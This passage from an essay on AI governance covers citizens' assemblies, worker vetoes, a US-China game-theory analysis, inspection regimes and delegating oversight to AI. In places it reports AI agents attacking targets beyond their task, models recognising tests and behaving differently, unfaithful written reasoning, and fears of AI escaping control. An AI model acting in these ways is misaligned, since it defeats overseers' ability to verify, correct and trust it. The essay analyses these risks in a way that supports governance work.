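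Some groundwork for global citizen deliberation already exists. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent global assembly that organisers were setting up, with climate change as its first subject. In 2022, Meta ran an online forum in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. Landemore takes this as proof that deliberation can work on a large scale. But Meta had far less to lose from advice about harassment than a government would from advice to slow down its AI industry.

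### When a thousand Americans wrote principles for a model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether the public could help write the principles used to train a chatbot. They recruited about 1,000 Americans, who proposed 1,127 principles on an online platform called Polis and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

Software sorted the participants into groups with similar opinions, and the researchers kept statements that were popular in every group. This excluded divisive ideas, such as putting the common good ahead of individual liberty. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them for use in training. About half of the resulting list matched principles Anthropic had already written.

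Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's version gave less biased answers on a test covering nine social categories. Landemore concludes that public input can improve a model as well as confer legitimacy. However, one comparison between two small models is weak evidence that public input can improve a model. As for legitimacy, the participants voted on short statements without questioning experts or debating with one another, so the exercise resembled an unusually open survey more than an assembly.

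Little came of the project. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, about respecting disability rights. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on the programme, says the results never came close to what the company's reach made possible. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave. A small internal team wrote it, with input from outside experts and Claude.

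Anthropic was free to decide whether to consult the public, what to do with the answers and whether to ask again. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) has since suggested a "People's AI Constitution Council" but leaves its precise form open. Unless such a council had rights that the company couldn't withdraw, the company could ignore its advice or stop consulting it.

### Who asks the question and who explains it

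The polls show that whoever chooses the question has a lot of power over the answer. An assembly asked how to slow AI until it is safe will probably give different advice from one asked how a country can safely stay ahead of China. Developers have an interest in which question is asked, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that AI labs already fund research inspired by citizens' assemblies.

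Since 2019, Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn from former members of citizens' assemblies, that chooses the topics for new assemblies. A similar council for AI could help prevent a government or company from limiting the discussion to harmless subjects.

Experts can steer a citizens' assembly too. A member who hears that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus can't check this herself, and if all the witnesses share an assumption, she may never learn that anyone disputes it. Letting members call their own witnesses helps when the disagreement is public. When the relevant test results are secret, members also need an independent adviser with the right to see them. Legislators and judges depend on experts as well, so this is more a reason to improve the evidence than to exclude citizens.

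Slowness is a more serious problem. Ireland's assembly took five months to consider abortion alone, and the referendum came 13 months later. Frontier developers now release important new models faster than that. DemNext, which promotes assemblies, accepts that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale.

Under Landemore's August plan, AI models would first question people around the world and, within months, draft a statement of what they want. Online discussions and then national and global assemblies would correct the draft if time allowed. This is fast, but it relies on the companies' own chatbots to summarise what people think of the companies. Landemore admits that these models can express more extreme values than people in any of the countries surveyed, and that they tend to understate moral differences.

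It would be better to give citizens' assemblies decisions that don't have to be quick than to ask 100 people to judge a new model in ten days. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) proposes that assemblies set limits before an emergency, so that officials know how far they may go when they have to act fast. Assemblies could also review afterwards whether officials had acted legitimately.

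### Unaccountable if binding, ignored if advisory

Voters can't remove the members of a citizens' assembly, which Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemNext, sees as an advantage. She argues in Denizen's *Citizens' Assemblies* that people who can't be re-elected don't have to think about campaign money or the next election. But they also face no penalty for a careless decision, and everyone else has to live with it. Brennan and Freiman, in *Demographic Tokenism in Lottocracy*, point out that lotteries would give power to only a small number of citizens. With 1,000 seats for 8 billion people, someone who bears the risk would have about a one in 8 million chance of being chosen, and would otherwise have to settle for having someone similar in the assembly.

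The result also depends on who happens to be selected. If 60% of the public supports a proposal, a random group of 100 will contain a majority in favour about 97% of the time. If support is 52%, the figure falls to about 62%. Deliberation may change people's minds, but when the public is closely divided, a different random group could easily have reached a different answer.

These problems matter less if an assembly only gives advice, but then politicians can ignore it. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter". Its 150 members produced 149 proposals, and he rejected three immediately. The government weakened or dropped many others, and in 2021 the members rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

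An assembly could have influence without having the final word. A law could require the legislature to hold a recorded vote on each recommendation within, say, 60 days, and to send the most important ones to a referendum. Politicians could still reject a recommendation, but they would have to do so publicly, and voters could hold them to account.

### What employees could add

An assembly's members would need months to learn what a developer's staff already know. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their signatures have influence but do not legally bind the government.

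The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025) would give employees a formal veto. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, she argues that outside regulators will always know less than insiders, and that protecting whistleblowers is not enough. She proposes that workers elect a second chamber alongside the investors' board. Each chamber could veto major strategic decisions, and the two would choose the top managers together. This goes further than the German system, in which workers at large companies elect half of the supervisory board but investors choose the chair, who breaks ties.

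Her proposal assumes that workers and investors want different things, but many employees at frontier developers are also investors. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Anthropic's listing left hundreds of its employees with more than $100 million each. If delaying a model cut the share price by 5%, someone with $100 million in shares would lose $5 million. Workers may also side with management. A workers' chamber at OpenAI would probably have vetoed Altman's dismissal in 2023.

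The public did not choose the employees either. The employees know more than other citizens about the risk of a release, but they have no better claim to decide how much risk other people should take.

| | Election | Selection by lot | Employee representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | All adult citizens | Usually a few hundred people at most | The company's staff |
| What do they know about AI? | Mostly what the news and campaigns tell them | What they learn from witnesses | How the company builds and tests its models |
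| What could distort their judgment? | Party loyalty and other issues | The organisers' choice of question and experts | Their pay and shares |
| Who can remove the decision-makers? | Voters | Nobody, but they serve briefly | Their colleagues |
| What are they best at? | Approving laws and replacing governments | Judging which risks are acceptable | Noticing danger early |

A country could have a citizens' assembly recommend the highest risk that any developer may take, and elected legislators vote on whether to make that limit law. A regulator would apply it to particular models. Staff representatives at each developer, barred from owning shares in the company, could delay a release for two weeks if they thought it broke the limit, to give the regulator time to inspect the model. Citizens would then have the deciding voice on the level of risk without having to evaluate each release, though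 people in other countries would face the same risk without a vote.

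## Can any body bind developers in rival countries?

American legislators could limit the risks that developers may take, but a company in Hangzhou would not have to comply. The European Union can fine foreign developers that sell to Europeans, but it has little power over those that don't. A virus designed with a foreign model can still cross the border. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) conclude in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national rules may fail to manage AI's risks even within the country that adopts them.

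Competition with foreign rivals also weakens rules at home. Anthropic cited the danger of falling behind when it dropped its promise to pause, and governments reason the same way. Landemore and Tang describe a race between companies nested inside a race between states. American companies and officials mainly argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if America slowed down, so ending the international race would remove the best excuse for the domestic one.

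### Two games with the same moves

Suppose two governments each choose whether to restrain their developers or let them race, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each most wants to race while the other holds back, whereas in a *stag hunt*, each most wants both to hold back.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
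| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| It races while its rival restrains | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains while its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. Promises don't help, because each country gains by breaking them. But if an institution could reliably penalize any country that raced by more than 1 point, holding back would become the better choice.

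The countries can also punish each other if they play repeatedly. A government that cheats gains 1 point immediately, then loses 1 point in every later round because its rival has started racing too. Cheating therefore leaves the government worse off unless it cares little about the future or a single round's lead wins permanently.

In the stag hunt, the better choice depends on how much a government trusts its rival. If p is the probability that the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better if p is above one half.

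The worse it is to fall behind, the more confident a government must be that its rival will also show restraint. If restraining alone scored −5 instead of 1, the government would have to be more than 87.5% sure. Inspectors' reports can raise that confidence. They can also give early warning of cheating, which gives the other country time to respond and makes misplaced trust less harmful. If early warning brought the score from −5 back to 1, confidence of just over 50% would again be enough.

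### Which game are the United States and China playing?

Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt, because a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. Whether they are right depends partly on what a lead would bring. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would count for so little. Racing alone would be tempting if a six-month lead let one country disable the other's weapons, but much less so if it brought only six months of better software.

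The danger of racing matters too, because an AI system that escapes control could harm the country that built it. Suppose a government values a lead at 10 points and a disaster at -100. It should prefer racing alone to shared restraint only if racing adds less than about 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. A government that puts the added risk at 2 percentage points is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that puts it at 20 is in a stag hunt, even if they value both outcomes the same.

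Both governments have to see the danger, because if one would race regardless, the other will expect this and race too. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping has said that it must develop under human control. These statements are weak evidence of what either leader would do with a decisive lead. Xi also sacrifices less by taking his position, because Chinese developers are behind the best American ones and have no lead to give up.

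### Four kinds of international body

Ho and colleagues compare several possible institutions, including a scientific panel, an agency that sets standards and may check compliance, and a joint research project. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, look instead to the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The precedents have quite different rules:

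| | Scientific panel | Standards and inspection agency | Joint laboratory | Shared consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | CERN, for particle physics | Intelsat, under its 1970s rules |
| Who votes? | Governments, by consensus | A board of 35 countries, mostly by majority | Member states, one vote each | Members in proportion to investment, none above 40% |
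| Who pays? | Governments, voluntarily | Members, largely according to national income | Members, according to national income | Members, according to how much they use the system |
| Who inspects members? | Nobody | The agency's own staff | Nobody | Nobody |
| How can a member leave? | It stops taking part | By written notice, though its treaty duties are separate | By written notice | By written notice |

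A scientific panel can't restrain anyone, but it could influence what kind of strategic situation governments think they are in. The United Nations already has one for AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The UN has also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state. The think tank Chatham House doubts that such bodies can constrain powerful states or companies. They cannot enforce anything, and seeking consensus tends to reduce an agreement to what the least willing country will accept.

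A joint laboratory would give researchers from many countries the computing power to study AI safety. Ho and colleagues warn that it might struggle to get access to companies' models, and that it could draw safety researchers away from the developers who need them. The laboratory would not stop its members from racing in their own laboratories. Governments could agree that only the joint laboratory may build the most advanced models, but then they would need inspectors to confirm that nobody else was building them.

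Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology. When the consortium began in 1964, the American company Comsat held 61% of it. Under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, members voted in proportion to their investment, and none could cast more than 40% of the votes. America's partners got a satellite network much sooner than they could have built one alone. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a better guide to AI than CERN, because advanced AI will have mainly commercial uses.

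An AI consortium could give the Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking equipment, a reason to support its rules. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 founded a rival, Intersputnik, with its allies. A consortium of the United States and its allies would similarly reduce the number of competitors without ending the race with China.

### What atomic inspectors can do

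Only the inspection agency, the IAEA, is designed to catch cheats. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and agree to let the IAEA check. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, don't have to accept inspections, though they have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. The two countries that matter most for AI have therefore never accepted the kind of inspection that an AI agreement would require.

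A country under full inspection declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors check its accounts against their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice if enough material for one bomb goes missing, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The original rules gave them little access to undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. Since 1997 countries have been able to sign an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples.

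If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's director general, who informs the board. The board tells the country to comply and reports the violation to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes.

South Africa is the agency's best-known success. It joined the treaty in 1991, and in 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that it had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart. The government let inspectors go almost anywhere. They compared old production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing.

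In 1992, samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors showed that North Korea had produced plutonium more often than it admitted, but the finding made little difference. North Korea refused to let the inspectors see two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council, which only called on it to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994, but the country expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month, and tested a bomb in 2006.

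South Africa wanted others to believe that it had disarmed, and inspections made that possible. North Korea wanted the bomb more than it feared the consequences. An agency like the IAEA is therefore much more useful in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. The agency would be even weaker if the suspected violator were the United States or China, since either could veto Security Council action against itself.

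### What an AI inspector would have to check

Large computing clusters are the easiest thing to find. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips about a month and draw roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling. Satellites can spot a data center of that size. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could also count chips as they leave the factory.

This method gets weaker every year. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. A cluster of 1,000 chips uses about as much power as a large office building, and a government could easily hide it in an ordinary data centre.

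Finding the chips doesn't reveal what they are being used for, because the same chips can run a model for customers in the afternoon and train a new one at night. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and that the developer later show inspectors a training run that accounts for it. Rival governments would need to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips, and no agreement yet requires chips to work this way.

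Inspectors would also have to check whether a developer was using its models to speed up its own research, and whether its declared safeguards worked. To do this, they would need to see the company's most valuable secrets. Chatham House reports that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. American developers would not welcome Chinese inspectors either. Inspectors could run agreed tests on a sealed computer inside the developer's building and take away only the results, but both sides would first have to examine the computer.

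The closest existing arrangement is the access Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to evaluators who work alongside their staff. Evaluators could use it to check whether those two companies keep their commitments, but it doesn't let anyone see what a Chinese laboratory is doing.

The speed of AI development makes it harder to bind developers in rival countries. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of bomb-ready material within about a month. An AI developer that had promised to wait two weeks could break that promise and finish the forbidden work between two monthly inspections.

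### The companies' calls to slow down

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay behind his September call for slower AI progress, argues that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. It also cites OpenAI's agents, which attacked targets unrelated to their task when they broke into Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

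Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

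Isaac's *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026) reports that Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in supporting a slower pace. Trump, however, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning. If everyone slows down equally, the company in front stays in front, so competitors have a reason to suspect Amodei's proposal even if he is sincere. A government could address that suspicion by setting the same limits for everyone, at least within its own borders.

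At the end of November Amodei said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, his company, Anthropic, will not use it for research on improving later models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six such waits would add at most 84 days, and probably less, because Anthropic could keep using its older models for the research during each wait.

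The six-week delay is probably a greater sacrifice for Anthropic, and it is some evidence that the company will give up time without a promise from its rivals. But Anthropic sets the waiting period itself, so it can also shorten it.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China discussed AI in the autumn of 2026 despite their rivalry. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the countries would speed up work on military crisis communications.

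A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other suits a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too. If a Chinese company's AI agents accidentally broke into an American hospital's network, the Chinese government could explain this before the US government treated the intrusion as an attack. The channel requires no inspectors, and neither country gives up any lead it has in AI by using it.

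Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes Trump as opposing global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on its security risks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) nevertheless reports that they agreed to establish basic safeguards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation within two seconds is still technically involved.

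This cooperation had limits. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, including chips that Chinese users rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

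Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) supports the incident channel, rejects a complete pause, and argues that Washington should coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Coordination and export controls are in tension. The controls make it safer for the United States to slow down, because China would find it harder to overtake. But they also give Beijing a reason to think that Washington wants to win the race rather than end it. China might accept slower progress under export controls if it feared an AI disaster enough, and it would be easier to persuade if American developers visibly slowed down too.

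### A world authority or an unchecked race

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors. No country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. America would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union expected its opponents to outvote it and wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, had far weaker powers, which is partly why governments accepted it.

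A strong authority over AI would raise similar fears. An agency that could shut down any data centre would hold power over every modern economy, and citizens of a country it treated unfairly could not vote out the agency's leaders. One powerful government might come to control it. If the agency also ran the world's only advanced AI project, whoever captured it would face no rival strong enough to resist them. A global citizens' assembly could give the public a voice in the agency, but could not by itself make officials obey. A mistake in the founding treaty might also be very hard to correct.

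An unchecked AI race is hardly more accountable, because it leaves decisions about everyone's safety to a few companies and two governments that fear each other.

A body that can inspect and publish its findings, but can't give orders, would avoid the worst of both dangers. Governments would keep the power to respond, and a country that was misled could resume development. This might well be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would work only if cheating was detected before it produced a decisive lead. Neither great power is likely to accept a stronger body that could punish it.

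Governments may not create even a modest inspectorate until there is a crisis. Chatham House expects serious cooperation on AI only when doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than coordinating, and the IAEA gained its wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. But governments can develop tamper-resistant chips and test inspection methods before they agree on any limits. If they wait until after a disaster, they may be ready to sign an agreement before anyone can verify compliance with it.

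## Should AI systems do part of the governing?

An inspector can enforce an agreement only if she can tell whether a developer is keeping it, and this becomes harder for a person to do alone as AI models improve. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight depends on overseers being able to independently evaluate what they oversee. If they no longer can, one remedy is to give them AI systems of their own, but it then matters how much of their job those systems take over.

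### Where oversight is already strained

Rost rated six arrangements for overseeing AI. He chose ones that were operating in 2026, had enough published documents, and differed in features such as level of government and AI capability. He left out China because he can't read its regulations in Chinese, and self-driving cars because no comprehensive national regime exists for them.

His six criteria come from political theory. They include *legitimacy*, which here means justifying decisions in terms that the people bound by them could accept. *Corrigibility* means that someone outside the system can correct or stop it, and *non-domination* means that the people affected can effectively contest decisions. *Subsidiarity* means that authority sits at the right level of government, and *resilience* means that the arrangement would survive the failure of one part.

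| | Legitimacy | Non-domination | Accountability | Subsidiarity | Corrigibility | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| FDA rules for medical AI | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strong | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Nuclear inspections (as a model for AI) | Adequate | Strained | Strong | Strong | Strained | Adequate |
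| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing | Strained | Strained | Failing |

Corrigibility and resilience seem to depend mostly on good design, because an official can order a system shut down without understanding how it works. The British institute fails on corrigibility because developers cooperate with it voluntarily, which Parliament could change. The FDA regulates medical devices that keep changing by agreeing in advance which changes a manufacturer may make without a new review. A regulator could try the same with frontier models.

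Rost is more pessimistic about legitimacy and non-domination, because people can't accept or contest reasons they can't follow. Publishing more information helps when a company is merely keeping a secret, but much less when a model can recognise a test and behave differently. He cites research in which models recognised tests with almost 80% accuracy.

Rost made all the ratings himself, using a framework he had developed, and he offers the patterns as hypotheses. The most capable AI also has the youngest and weakest institutions, so six cases can't show whether capability or weak institutions cause the strain. His table gives some reason to doubt the pessimistic half. Sentencing software is strained on both legitimacy and non-domination, yet it predicts reoffending hardly better than untrained volunteers do. The obstacle there is a trade secret, while the voluntary commitments fail on legitimacy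 because no legislature approved them. A statute could fix both problems.

### How far to delegate

An AI assistant could help officials follow what a frontier model is doing, but then they would have to judge the assistant. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that legislatures already have this problem with government agencies, which know more than the politicians who create them and may drift from their original purpose. American administrative law developed rules for giving such agencies power while still checking them. Different rules matter most at different steps of delegation:

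| What the AI does | What people still do | Most useful rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers evidence | Check it and decide what it means | Keep a full record |
| Drafts rules | Debate, amend and adopt them | Let the public comment |
| Recommends a decision | Accept or reject it | Give the true reasons |
| Decides, subject to appeal | Hear appeals | Let a reviewer examine the reasons |
| Decides finally | Replace the system if it does badly | Limit the subject in advance |

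At every step, people have more reason to delegate to an AI system if it has superior expertise, and less if they doubt its aims. When Congress delegates to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be especially explicit about very important questions. Caputo suggests that people may need to decide some matters themselves, or at least give the AI close instructions, for example on critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI. An AI could still research a threshold for when a developer must run a full set of safety tests, and propose it to an accountable official.

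Reviewers don't need to be experts to be useful. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned a federal agency's decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The judges were not engineers, but they could see that the agency had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

A court judges an agency by the reasons it had when it acted, and ignores better ones that its lawyers think of later. This rule is harder to apply to AI. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings and written reasoning will reveal more about its motives than we can learn about an official's, but in early 2025 that was still a long way off. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. Later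 models may do better, but a regulator should measure how accurately a model reports its reasons before relying on its explanations.

Caputo calls his framework preliminary, and the law he borrows from is changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) add that the standards for delegation, reason-giving and judicial review still assume that the official is human.

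### An AI reviews a safety report

Suppose a developer must show a regulator that its new model rarely helps with cyberattacks. The developer reports that the model failed 100 of 10,000 tests, or 1%. The regulator has five specialists and thirty days, so it gives the report and all the test records to an AI reviewer.

The AI finds 400 further tests that the company threw out as faulty. The model being tested had given forbidden help in 120 of them. If all 400 tests were valid, the failure rate is 220 out of 10,400, or 2.1%. This is a good use of AI because the specialists can check its findings by reading the 400 records, which takes about 33 hours at five minutes each. They should also read some records that the AI did not flag. If they pick 300 of these at random and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged records contain a problem they would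 recognise.

The AI could next draft a rule requiring developers to explain every test they discard. Other developers might object in public comments, before the rule took effect, that some tests are faulty.

If the AI recommends blocking the release, a named official should have to sign the decision. But she may sign whatever the AI recommends without checking it. The regulator can test for this by occasionally giving officials recommendations that contain deliberate mistakes and counting how many they catch.

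If the AI's decisions were final unless appealed, appeals would correct only one kind of mistake, the blocking of safe models. Suppose 10 of 100 models are unsafe and the AI gets 10% of cases wrong in each group. It blocks nine safe models and approves one unsafe one. The developers of the nine safe models appeal, but nobody challenges the unsafe approval on the public's behalf unless the law creates an advocate with the right to do so. Until it does, it would be safer to let the AI put a release on hold for a few days but leave approvals to people.

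The AI should not make the final decision on a release, because a company that can use the same model as the regulator can reword its report until it passes. If each version of a bad report has a 5% chance of passing, and the errors are independent, a company that tries twenty versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes. The regulator could keep its reviewing system private, but the best models come from the companies it regulates. A regulator using Claude to review Anthropic's reports would at least want a second review from a model that Anthropic didn't train.

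### The quarrel over handing over decisions

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about delegating much more to AI systems. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at Anthropic think humans should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. The report relied on unnamed sources, who described a consensus among "some employees". Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

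Rivals had already been attacking the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

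*Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei used the same phrase about handing governance to AI. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". But he said he had mixed views on automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also quotes Amodei's charge that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

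The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic's chief did not address his earlier remarks in his denial. In February he had said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That is compatible with his denial if he meant tasks such as driving. It is harder to reconcile the denial with a 2024 essay in which he imagined an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He presented this as one possibility and said the system could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do.

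None of the three executives defends rule by AI, so the disagreement is partly about tone. Others in the industry expect it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that people in the industry share "the intuition that it is inevitable", whether or not they think it good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want AI to rule but saw no other option once superintelligence exists, and who thought AI rule much better than everyone dying. There are other possibilities, but people who believe these are the only two have little reason to work on them.

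### Where a task ends and governing begins

Amodei's distinction between doing tasks and governing is sound, but he didn't define it precisely enough. In a task, someone else has set the goal, and people can check the result and stop the work. Governing means choosing between goals when people disagree, and making the decision binding on those who opposed it.

For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges will halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%. A computer can apply that rule faster than any official, but people chose the 7% threshold. Similarly, an AI that finds the best match for a donated kidney is doing a task, but it would be governing if it also decided whether young patients should come before those who have waited longest.

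A technical task can also gradually become a governing one. Caputo notes that AI companies already use software to decide how much computing power each user's question gets. This is a technical matter as long as it only makes answers slightly better or worse. But if access to AI becomes essential for finding work or getting medical advice, the same software will be distributing a basic necessity, and people will need a way to challenge its decisions.

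### Training a model to refuse

AI could also constrain power by refusing some orders, without making policy decisions. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse to take illegal actions, even ones that would benefit the people they work for. Human agents already have this duty, so an accountant can't excuse fraud by saying that her client asked for it.

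The idea matters most for the coups that Davidson and colleagues fear, in which AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might have refused. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. One test of legitimacy is whether the power would remain subject to checks such as courts and elections. An order to drag lawmakers out of a parliament would easily fail that test. But a careful plotter would ask separate copies of the model to reroute some buses, switch off a few phone masts and list addresses, and each request might look innocent.

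An AI system that obeys the law can also help the wrong side. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. If a usurper makes his decrees law, a model trained only to follow the law might refuse to help his opponents. A model that judges legitimacy for itself avoids this problem, but its developer then makes a political judgment for millions of users.

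In Claude's case, Anthropic's staff made most of that judgment. *Claude’s Constitution* says that it is the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, but that Claude's behaviour may fall short of that vision. It also covers only the general-access models, and some specialised models "don't fully fit" it. A government is more likely than most customers to want a specialised model.

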